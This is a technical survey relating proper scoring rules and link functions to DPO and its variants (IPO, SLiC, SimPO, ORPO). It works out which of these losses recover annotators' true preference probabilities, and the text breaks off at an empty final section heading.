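# Proper scoring rules and the losses used to train language models on preferences

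## Scoring rules, preference data and the losses that learn from it

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A training procedure uses many such marks to adjust the model so that it favours answers like the preferred ones. It does this by gradually reducing a *loss*, a single number that depends on the model's probabilities and the annotators' marks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these losses, usually abbreviated to DPO, and many variants followed.

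Statistics has an older theory of losses, developed around weather forecasters and other people who state probabilities for a living. It centers on the *proper scoring rule*, a grading scheme under which a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. This theory raises the question of whether a preference loss rewards a model for reporting what people prefer, and what else it rewards. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces DPO to a model of human choice from the 1950s and to the theory of proper scoring that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971.

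A tuned model can be right or wrong both as a forecast of how likely an annotator is to prefer one answer to another and as a *policy*, a probability distribution over every answer it could write to the prompt. A loss may score the forecast correctly without determining the distribution over answers. Most developers also wouldn't want that distribution to match how common each opinion is. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of it but should not assert it in half of its replies.

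### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function S(p, y) that grades a stated probability p once the outcome y is known, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. A lower score is better here, as with a loss. Ziegel's lecture slides, *Proper scoring rules* (2025), follow the same convention. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), treats scores as rewards, so its signs are reversed.

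Suppose the event has true probability η. A forecaster who states p can expect the score

η S(p, 1) + (1 − η) S(p, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every η, stating p = η minimizes this expectation. It is *strictly proper* if p = η is always the only minimizer.

Take an event with probability 0.7, say that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer A to answer B. The log score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (y − p)², and the absolute-error score is |y − p|. The expected scores for four possible statements are these:

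| Stated probability | Log score | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected log score has slope −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at its minimum, p = 0.7. The expected Brier score, 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², has the same minimum. Both rules are strictly proper. The expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls until p = 1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 minimizes it by reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same rule in its reward form, the linear score, where the forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. The linear score has intuitive appeal, but it encourages her to overstate probabilities where her true distribution peaks.

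A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score assigns a penalty of 1 when the outcome the forecaster called less likely occurs. With η = 0.7, every stated probability above one half has an expected score of 0.3. Stating 0.7 is optimal, but so is stating 0.51 or 0.99, so an observer can infer only which side of one half the forecaster's belief is on.

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) describes differentiable proper losses by the slope of their expected score with respect to p, which always has the form (p − η) w(p), where the weight w is never negative. Moving p towards η therefore never increases the expected score, and proper losses differ only in how steeply they penalise an error at each value of p. For the Brier score, w is constant. For the log score, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so the log score penalises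 confident mistakes much more heavily. Savage characterised proper rules geometrically. If an honest forecaster's expected score is plotted against η, the curve is concave for a proper rule, and stating p amounts to choosing the tangent to the curve at p. Tangents to a concave curve lie on or above it, so no other forecast can have a lower expected score than the honest one.

Savage credited the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier with the earliest known proper rule, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) places Savage's article among the 1970s work that made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Sono's Japanese-language commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), quotes at length from the article's final section, which is on practice. There, Savage imagines an oil company that consults a geologist about a well. If the company will drill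 regardless, it can use any proper rule to pay the geologist afterwards. If it drills only when the geologist is optimistic, a pessimistic forecast can't be scored because there is no outcome to compare it with. Savage thought this problem was ubiquitous. Preference data has a similar problem, since annotators can compare only the answers they are shown.

Scoring rules can also be used to fit models. Gneiting and Raftery note that if one chooses a model's parameters by optimising the average of a strictly proper score over a sample, the estimate approaches the true parameter as the sample grows. This assumes that some member of the model family is correct. With the log score, the procedure is maximum likelihood.

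### Links and composite losses

A language model does not normally output preference probabilities, but we can use it to compute a score s for each answer. This score is a number assigned to a piece of text, not the grade a scoring rule gives a forecast. The difference between the scores, Δ = s(first answer) − s(second answer), can be any real number. A *link* turns Δ into a predicted probability that the first answer wins. The usual choice is the logistic function σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which maps 0 to 0.5 and 0.85 to about 0.7. Statisticians, including Reid and Williamson, often use "link" for the opposite conversion, from probability to score. Reid and Williamson call a scoring rule combined with such a conversion a *composite loss*.

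The log score with the logistic link gives the logistic loss, −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)), for a pair whose first answer won. If the first answer wins 70% of the time, the expected loss is smallest at Δ = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This value is the *population minimiser*, the estimate we would get from unlimited data, and σ maps it back to 0.7.

One can also start from a loss and look for its link. Let φ(Δ) be a loss that depends on the model only through the winner's score minus the loser's; such losses are *margin-based*. Over many annotators the expected loss for a pair is η φ(Δ) + (1 − η) φ(−Δ). Setting its slope to zero and solving for η gives

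η = φ′(−Δ) / (φ′(−Δ) + φ′(Δ)).

Reid and Williamson prove that a differentiable margin-based loss is a proper composite loss exactly when it is paired with this link. Reading the scores through another link gives wrong probabilities even after perfect training. For example, the exponential loss e^(−Δ), used in boosting, has the link 1/(1 + e^(−2Δ)). When η = 0.7, training settles at Δ ≈ 0.42, which the ordinary logistic function would convert to 0.60. Where φ has flat stretches, the formula may not determine a unique link.

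### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and observations. They describe *sharpness* as how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the observations, and say the aim of forecasting is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

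The usual summary in machine learning is the expected calibration error. One sorts N forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes in each bin the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with weights equal to each bin's share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |frequency in bin b − average forecast in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b. Suppose a model says 0.9 on 60 questions and is right on 45 of them, then says 0.6 on 40 questions and is right on 24. The first bin has a gap of 0.15, the second has none, and the error is 0.09.

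A low expected calibration error doesn't prove that a model can predict preferences well. Suppose an experimenter shuffles each pair so that the preferred answer comes first half the time. A model that assigns every pair a 0.5 probability that the first answer is preferred has zero calibration error, even though it can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. A model that correctly assigns 0.7 to half the pairs and 0.3 to the rest also has zero error, but its Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the first model's 0.25. Calibration error and proper scores measure different things, so a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

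### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a *chosen* answer y⁺ and a *rejected* answer y⁻. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model already trained on demonstrations of good replies generates both answers, and a human labeller picks one. Each pair has a *preference probability* η, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator would prefer the first answer to the second. When each pair has only one label, the learner sees which answer won but not η, so it has to pool labels across similar pairs.

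Pooling needs an assumption, and the common one is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. It gives every answer a number r, here called its reward, such that

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference of two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model also links the probabilities of different pairs. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds multiply to (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, so A must beat C with probability 0.84. Real annotators' preferences may not follow this pattern. Annotators may also find two answers incomparable, which the model cannot express because its two probabilities always sum to one. Zhou and colleagues build a more general model of choice in which an annotator can abstain.

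The older route from preferences to a tuned model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps after the demonstrations. The first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which is the log score of the Bradley–Terry forecast. The second adjusts the policy π to earn high reward without straying far from a frozen starting point, the *reference policy* π₀. For each prompt it maximises

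E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over answers y from π. The penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Here π(y) means the probability of the whole answer y given the prompt, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

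### Deriving DPO

The second step normally requires sampling text from the model during training and using an algorithm to reinforce the text that scores well. DPO uses a change of variables to avoid both.

The penalised objective has a known best policy. For a given prompt it is

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π⋆ into the objective. It becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆), whose first part does not depend on π and whose second part is largest, at zero, when π = π⋆. The formula is of little direct use, because Z runs over every text the model could write.

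Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The constant Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log(π⋆(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π⋆(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)).

What remains involves only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put the trainable policy π in place of π⋆, insert the difference into the reward model's loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

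−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ).

Training a policy this way therefore means fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, differing from it only by a constant for each prompt. In their experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat their reinforcement-learning baseline.

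When a policy is read as a forecast, a small β means that a modest preference corresponds to a large shift in probability from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to be about 4,800 times (that is, (7/3)¹⁰ times) what it is under the reference policy.

The derivation also assumes that π₀ resembles the model that wrote the answers, but developers often reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fit a reference policy to the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.

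### Five losses in one notation

Many variants of DPO soon followed. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen objectives and fit the margin-based ones into a single template, a function of the difference between two transformed log-probabilities, minus a constant, plus an optional term for the chosen answer alone. Five losses from 2023 and 2024 show the range. In each, Δ = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻), n is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) in an answer, and the *target margin* is a constant by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's.

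| Loss | Score s(y) | Loss shape | Target margin | Added likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) | −log σ(Δ) | none | none |
| IPO | log(π(y)/π₀(y)) | (Δ − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) | none |
| SLiC | log π(y) | max(0, γ − Δ) | γ | −λ log π(y′), for a good answer y′ |
| SimPO | (β/n) log π(y) | −log σ(Δ − γ) | γ | none |
| ORPO | log(p̄/(1 − p̄)), where log p̄ = (1/n) log π(y) | −λ log σ(Δ) | none | −(1/n) log π(y⁺) |

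Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) because they distrusted deriving the loss through rewards. They argued, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), that dropping the explicit reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so DPO can drift towards policies that always give the same answer. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the log-odds are infinite and the logistic loss keeps falling as Δ grows. IPO instead maximises the preference probability itself, less a KL penalty of strength τ, which leads to a squared-error loss with a finite target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

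The target in IPO is relative to the reference policy, so a policy can reach zero loss on a pair and still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. Suppose π₀ gives the rejected answer a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one's, and τ = 0.1, so that the target is 5. A policy with zero loss on this pair has reduced the gap by 5, which leaves the rejected answer's log-probability 3 higher.

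Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) dates from 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives its version for human feedback. "Calibration" here means ordering answers by likelihood, not the agreement between forecasts and frequencies defined above. The main part of the loss is a hinge, which falls linearly until Δ reaches γ and is zero from there on. The good answer y′ in the loss's second term either comes from the demonstration data or is the top-ranked of several candidates that the starting model generated.

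SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Without the division, a long answer tends to score lower than a short one merely because its probability is a product of more token probabilities. ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed the same year, also works without a reference policy. It takes the geometric mean p̄ of each answer's token probabilities, converts it to odds, and compares the odds of the two answers. If p̄ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and Δ is about 0.41.

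The IPO, SLiC and SimPO losses each have a target margin, but they behave differently once Δ passes it. The IPO loss rises again, which pushes the scores back together. The SLiC hinge loss stays at zero, so it no longer affects the scores. SimPO's loss is still log 2 ≈ 0.69 at the target and keeps shrinking as Δ grows, so its γ shifts the curve but doesn't set a stopping point.

The likelihood terms in SLiC and ORPO depend on the absolute probability of an answer, which Δ does not capture. In DPO, halving the policy's probability for both answers of a pair leaves Δ, and so the loss, unchanged. The loss can even fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement. A term such as −log π(y⁺) is a log score for the policy as a forecast of the text itself, and halving π(y⁺) raises it by log 2 regardless of the rejected answer's probability.

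## Which losses recover the true preference probability of a pair

Suppose that a very large number of annotators compare the same two answers and that a share η of them prefer the first. Suppose also that training can give this pair any score difference Δ, regardless of the other pairs. If a loss leads to the wrong probability even under these generous assumptions, more data and a larger model will not help, because the error comes from the loss or from how someone interprets its output.

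The expected value of a margin-based loss φ is again

η φ(Δ) + (1 − η) φ(−Δ).

For each loss, we can find the Δ that minimises this expression and check whether different values of η always give different values of Δ. If they do, a link function maps Δ back to η.

### The logistic, squared and hinge losses

For DPO, the slope of the expected loss is σ(Δ) − η, which rises with Δ and is zero only at

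Δ = log(η/(1 − η)).

The expected logistic loss is minimised when Δ equals the log-odds of the preference, so σ(Δ) returns η exactly. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a function of the prompt and two answers minimises this loss over all pairs if and only if it equals these log-odds almost everywhere. It then has the right sign wherever there is a majority, so it predicts the winner as often as any function can. They present both facts as standard properties of the logistic loss. The proof covers functions that can treat every pair separately, which a difference of two scores can't always do.

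For IPO, write c for the target 1/(2τ). The expected loss is

η(Δ − c)² + (1 − η)(Δ + c)² = Δ² − 2c(2η − 1)Δ + c²,

a parabola with its lowest point at Δ = c(2η − 1). Solving for η gives the link p = 1/2 + τΔ, a straight line. If we substitute Δ = c(2p − 1) back into the loss, it becomes 4c²(1 − p)² when the first answer wins and 4c²p² when it loses. That is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, so IPO is as strictly proper as DPO and differs from it in the score and the link.

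The two losses nevertheless produce very different policies. With τ = 0.1, a preference of 0.9 gives an IPO difference of 4, which multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the reference policy by e⁴ ≈ 55. DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies it by about e²². When the annotators are unanimous, the IPO factor is e⁵, while DPO has no finite solution.

The hinge loss in SLiC, max(0, γ − Δ), is worse because its minimizer shows which answer the majority prefers but not the size of the majority. For Δ between −γ and γ, the expected loss is the straight line γ − (2η − 1)Δ. If η is above one half, this line falls until Δ = γ, and past that point the expected loss rises unless η = 1. The minimum is therefore at Δ = γ whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. Under the linear link p = 1/2 + Δ/(2γ), the hinge is the absolute-error score, which also rewards exaggerated probabilities.

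SLiC also has a likelihood term, which *SLiC-HF* (2023) includes to keep the policy close to the supervised model. This term can change where training stops. The hinge's expected slope is −(2η − 1), so a larger majority pulls harder against the likelihood term, and the final Δ may depend partly on η. But that dependence varies with λ and the text y′, so no fixed link can recover η from Δ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that the margin can also depend on the prompt.

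ORPO's odds-ratio term uses the logistic loss, and minimizing it alone recovers the log-odds of η. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes ORPO as merging supervised fine-tuning and preference learning into one stage, and the likelihood term that does this again changes the result. Suppose η = 0.6 and the policy puts all its probability on two one-token answers. The likelihood term alone is lowest when π(first) = 0.6. The odds-ratio term alone is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, which happens at π(first) ≈ 0.55 because the ratio of the two odds is the square of the ratio of the two probabilities. Each term is a proper score for its own forecast, but π(first) and σ(Δ) can't both equal 0.6. The combined minimum therefore lies between these two points, where σ(Δ) is between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on λ.

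### A family of convex losses

All three curves have long histories in classification. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) drew on this history to put the losses into one family, treating preference learning as a two-class problem of predicting which of two answers wins. Any convex function f that slopes downward at zero then gives a preference loss f(βρ), where ρ is the chosen answer's log(π/π₀) minus the rejected answer's. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss gives SLiC without its likelihood term, and (βρ − 1)² gives IPO, with β = 2τ. Other classification losses, such as the exponential loss, had no counterpart in preference tuning at the time.

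The downward slope at zero guarantees only that the minimiser has the right sign. Tang and colleagues note this and add that the predictions of different losses can otherwise differ drastically. The exponential loss, for example, is minimised at half the log-odds. The Savage loss, also on their list, is 1/(1 + e^Δ)². This equals (1 − σ(Δ))², which is the Brier score with the logistic link, and its minimiser is the full log-odds, the same as DPO's.

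The Savage loss isn't convex, although the paper's table lists it among convex losses. It is concave where the model gives the actual winner less than a one-in-three chance, and it flattens out as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A mislabelled pair therefore has less influence than under DPO, but so does a correctly labelled pair that the model gets wrong. Reid and Williamson show why a loss can be proper without being convex. For any proper score with an invertible, differentiable link, the expected loss on a single pair has only one minimum, though the sum over many pairs may have several local minima.

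The choice of loss made little difference to the summaries that Tang and colleagues generated. They trained small models with six losses at β = 0.1 and had PaLM 2, a larger language model, compare their summaries. The win rates ranged from 46% to 53%, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. But the experiment didn't measure the models' estimates of how large a majority would prefer one summary to another, so it can't distinguish a loss that recovers η from one that recovers only whether η is above or below 1/2.

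A later classification, *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025), has the same limitation. It examines 33 objectives, reduces 25 of them to canonical forms, and calls two objectives equivalent if they imply the same preference orderings and optimal decisions. It puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class, but the SimPO score it uses omits the target margin, which changes the probability that a given Δ represents.

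### What a target margin does to the forecast

SimPO's loss is log(1 + e^(γ−Δ)). At the minimum, the upward push from annotators who choose the first answer balances the downward push from those who choose the second:

η / (1 + e^(Δ−γ)) = (1 − η) / (1 + e^(−Δ−γ)).

Rearranging gives

η/(1 − η) = (1 + e^(Δ−γ)) / (1 + e^(−Δ−γ)).

The right-hand side increases from zero to infinity as Δ does, so every η between 0 and 1 has exactly one minimiser. The loss is strictly proper under the link

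p = (1 + e^(Δ−γ)) / (2 + e^(Δ−γ) + e^(−Δ−γ)),

which reduces to σ(Δ) when γ = 0. Anyone who uses σ(Δ) with a positive margin will get overconfident forecasts. Take γ = 1 and η = 0.6. The odds are 1.5, and the equation becomes a quadratic in e^Δ with the positive root 2.08, so Δ ≈ 0.73. The ordinary logistic function turns this into 0.675.

A second misreading of the same number comes from putting the margin inside the predicted probability, as descriptions of SimPO often do. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), for example, writes the chance of a preference as σ(Δ − γ). For the pair above, that formula gives 0.43 to an answer that 60% of annotators prefer. With the answers swapped, it gives 0.15, so the two probabilities add up to 0.58 rather than 1.

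The following values are calculated from the loss formulas by solving the balance equations for a moderate and a strong preference. They use τ = 0.1 for IPO and γ = 1 for SLiC and SimPO.

| Loss | Δ if η = 0.6 | Δ if η = 0.9 | σ(Δ) in the two cases | Link that returns η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.60 and 0.90 | σ(Δ) |
| IPO | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.73 and 0.98 | 1/2 + τΔ |
| SLiC, hinge only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 and 0.73 | none |
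| SimPO | 0.73 | 3.10 | 0.68 and 0.96 | the formula above |
| ORPO, odds ratio only | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.60 and 0.90 | σ(Δ) |

The size of SimPO's error depends on γ. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives 0.5 to 1.4 as typical values, for which σ(Δ) is between 0.63 and 0.72 when the true preference probability is 0.6. For pairs close to an even split, a first-order expansion shows that the margin multiplies DPO's minimiser by (1 + e^γ)/2, which is about 1.3 at γ = 0.5 and 2.5 at γ = 1.4. *The Alignment Paradox* also describes the margin's push as lasting until the gap in length-normalised log-probability reaches γ/β, but in the formula the push is still at half its full strength at that point. Disagreement among the annotators is what eventually stops Δ from growing.

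Reid and Williamson worked out the same link in 2009 for a different purpose. They studied smooth approximations to the hinge,

φ(v) = (1/α) log(1 + e^(α(1−v))).

With Δ = αv and γ = α, this is the logistic loss with a target margin, apart from a constant factor. It approaches the hinge as α grows (their text prints the limit as α → 0). At α = 20, preferences of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to v ≈ 0.97 and v ≈ 1.10, and both values approach 1 as α increases. A target margin therefore makes the logistic loss more like the hinge, with preferences of different strengths mapped to similar values of v. The preference probability can still be recovered in principle at any finite α, but small errors in the score cause large errors in the probability.

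People usually add margins to improve ranking, and some argue that correct ranking requires them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for instance, analyses the shifted logistic loss in terms of misclassified pairs. In the *SimPO* (2024) experiments, raising γ increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot replies, first rose and then fell, and the paper suggests a possible trade-off with a well-calibrated likelihood. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of Δ, so it can improve while σ(Δ) becomes a worse forecast.

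Since the link contains γ, the same score difference corresponds to different preference probabilities in models with different margins. This may partly explain why, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues, SimPO's margin is hard to interpret across datasets and to tune together with β. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) varies the margin during training. Its version of SimPO raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 31.5% to 37.3%. If γ differs from pair to pair, however, forecasting a pair's preference probability requires its γ as well as its Δ.

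### A proper score for almost any loss

So far we have started from a loss and looked for its link. Zhou and colleagues instead ask how much of DPO one can replace while keeping its two theoretical foundations, a model of human choice and a proper score. Their construction has three parts, which a designer can choose independently.

The first part is the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If the policy found by one round of training must also be the best starting point for another round, then the penalty is the excess expected score of some proper scoring rule, which is how much reporting the wrong distribution worsens the expected score. The log score gives the Kullback–Leibler penalty and therefore the difference of log-ratios in DPO. Other scores change how the policy's probabilities enter Δ, but the normalising constant, which is hard to compute, still cancels.

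The second part is the model of choice, in which an annotator may abstain. A set of axioms limits how abstention can work. For example, if people never abstain between A and B or between A and C, and prefer A both times, they should also be able to choose between B and C. From the axioms, Zhou and colleagues derive that the chance of choosing the first answer is F(Δ) for some increasing function F with

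F(Δ) + F(−Δ) ≤ 1.

Any shortfall from 1 is the chance of abstaining. The Bradley–Terry model is the case F = σ, which has no shortfall.

The third part is the loss ψ, which training applies to −Δ. For DPO, ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z). The paper's main result, Theorem 4.3, says that for any strictly increasing ψ and any strictly increasing function G with values between 0 and 1, there is a strictly proper score S(p, y) such that

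ψ(z) = S(G(z), 0).

The proof constructs a proper score. Inverting G and applying ψ gives S(p, 0), the penalty when an event doesn't happen. For the score to be proper, the slope of S(p, 1), the penalty when the event does happen, must be −(1 − p)/p times the slope of S(p, 0). Integrating that slope completes the score. The argument works for any G and doesn't require ψ to be convex. Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers of preference losses no longer need to justify them with a particular model of human choice.

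That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to recover the choice probabilities. A dataset records a winner and a loser, and training always applies ψ to the pair in that order. The objective therefore contains only the penalty S(p, 0), not the S(p, 1) that the proof constructs. Recovering the probabilities through G requires the two penalties to be mirror images, which holds for DPO but not in general.

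The theorem supplies a proper score that connects the logistic ψ to the choice model F(Δ) = σ(2Δ). But minimising the logistic loss on recorded choices still gives the ordinary log-odds, so applying F gives 0.69 for a pair whose true preference probability is 0.6. This agrees with Reid and Williamson's result that a differentiable margin-based loss has only one valid link, except where the loss is flat. A designer therefore cannot choose the loss and the link independently.

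The paper's own experiment illustrates the difference with a non-convex loss equal to e^(−Δ) for Δ above log(2/a) and to a − (a²/4)e^Δ below it, so that the penalty for a bad mistake levels off at a. When Δ exceeds log(a/2), the slopes for a win and a loss stay in the fixed ratio 1 to a²/4, and the link stops rising. It stops at 0.9 when a = 6 and at about 0.69 when a = 3. In the second case, Δ grows without limit whether 75% of annotators prefer an answer or all of them do. The loss is strictly monotonic, as the theorem requires, but preference probabilities above the link's maximum can't be recovered from Δ.

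Zhou and colleagues compared a non-convex loss, at three settings of a, with the exponential loss on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. An AI judge preferred the non-convex version in 53.0% of cases for a = 3, 54.5% for a = 6 and 44.6% for a = 10, averaged over two runs of what they call a toy experiment. The results show that a non-convex loss can produce competitive replies, but the experiment did not test its forecasts.

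### Where the known losses fit

The paper's table of variants describes each method by two scores. One determines how the policy's probabilities enter Δ, and the other determines the loss on the resulting choice.

| Method | Score that shapes Δ | Score for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log | log |
| ORPO | binary entropy | log |
| IPO | log | squared |
| RRHF | log | Matushita |
| AlphaPO | tempered log | log |

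The binary-entropy score treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no event. Its derivative is log(p/(1 − p)), which is why ORPO uses odds. The table leaves out ORPO's likelihood term, which causes the conflict in the one-token example. AlphaPO (2025) replaces log-probabilities with a power-like transformation. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can mean the part that shapes Δ is no longer proper.

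RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, matches the table only in a limit. The Matushita loss, (√(μ² + Δ²) − Δ)/2, is strictly proper for every positive μ. As μ → 0, it becomes the RRHF loss, max(0, −Δ), whose expected value is minimised at Δ = 0 for every η strictly between 0 and 1. The RRHF loss therefore doesn't recover η, or even which response is preferred, although it is a limit of strictly proper losses.

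IPO is also an awkward fit for Theorem 4.3, which requires a loss that always falls as Δ rises, whereas IPO's parabola turns upward at c. Zhou and colleagues exclude such losses from the theorem and cite an old concern in classification that they can cause problems during optimisation. This exclusion is consistent with the calculation that IPO is strictly proper, because the linear link yields probabilities only while Δ lies between −c and c. Inside that interval the loss falls steadily and is exactly the Brier score. Outside it, IPO continues the parabola, but Δ corresponds to no probability and the proper score is undefined.

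IPO's squared loss rises again once Δ passes its target c. This is harmless for a single pair with unlimited labels, because the minimiser c(2η − 1) always lies between −c and c. It matters when one model must fit many pairs and overshoots on some of them. If everyone prefers the first answer and the model reaches Δ = 3c, the loss is 4c², the same as at Δ = −c, which corresponds to a forecast that everyone prefers the second. The truncated quadratic loss in the family of Tang and colleagues removes this penalty by staying at zero past the target, and it has the same minimiser as IPO for every η strictly between 0 and 1. However, the rise in IPO's loss is useful when every label agrees, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

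### Can abstention justify a target margin?

Zhou and colleagues also use their framework to justify the target margin in SimPO, which they say had no formal justification before. Their Lemma 5.3 observes that adding a constant to one of the two penalties in a proper score leaves the score proper. The forecast can't affect how often that outcome occurs, so the constant adds the same amount to the expected score whatever the forecaster says. It does move the link that they pair with the loss. In SimPO's case the choice function becomes

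F(Δ) = σ(Δ − γ),

and a non-negative γ ensures that F(Δ) + F(−Δ) is at most 1. The 0.58 that looked like an arithmetic mistake in the earlier example now has an interpretation: annotators choose one of the answers 58% of the time and abstain otherwise.

We can test this interpretation by supposing that annotators really behave this way and asking whether SimPO's loss finds the Δ that describes them. Among the recorded choices, the odds in favour of the first answer are

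F(Δ)/F(−Δ) = (1 + e^(γ+Δ)) / (1 + e^(γ−Δ)).

Training finds the Δ at which the odds equal (1 + e^(Δ−γ))/(1 + e^(−Δ−γ)). Setting the two expressions for the odds equal and multiplying out gives cosh(Δ + γ) = cosh(Δ − γ). Minimising the loss on recorded choices therefore recovers F only if the pair is exactly tied (Δ = 0) or the loss has no margin (γ = 0).

The error can be large. Suppose γ = 1 and the true difference is Δ = 1. Annotators then choose the first answer 50% of the time, choose the second 12% of the time and abstain 38% of the time. The first answer wins about 81% of the recorded choices, and SimPO's loss reaches its minimum at Δ ≈ 2.21. Under the abstention model, a difference of 2.21 would mean 77% for the first answer, 4% for the second and 19% abstentions. SimPO's own symmetric link, however, converts 2.21 back to 0.81, the correct share of the recorded choices.

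This happens because the data contain no abstentions. The total F(Δ) + F(−Δ) grows as Δ moves away from zero, so the model can lower the loss just by assigning less probability to abstention, and nothing in the data penalises this. The lemma is still correct, because its score is proper for the event "the annotator chose the first answer" as long as abstentions count as cases where the event didn't happen. Preference datasets that keep only winners and losers omit those cases.

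If the annotators' abstentions are available, the repair is straightforward. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The chance of a win is again σ(Δ − γ), and the chance of a tie is

(e^(2γ) − 1) σ(Δ − γ) σ(−Δ − γ),

which is precisely what the two winning probabilities leave over. The extended loss applies −log σ(Δ − γ) to wins, exactly as SimPO's does, but it adds a separate term for ties that is lowest at Δ = 0. With all three outcomes in the data, this is the log score for a three-way forecast, and its minimiser is the true Δ. Where only the choices survive, one can instead use the log score of F(Δ)/(F(Δ) + F(−Δ)), the probability of a win given that the annotator chose. That recovers Δ when γ is known, but the choices for a single pair can't determine γ as well.

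## What the guarantees lose with cyclic preferences, limited models and few labels

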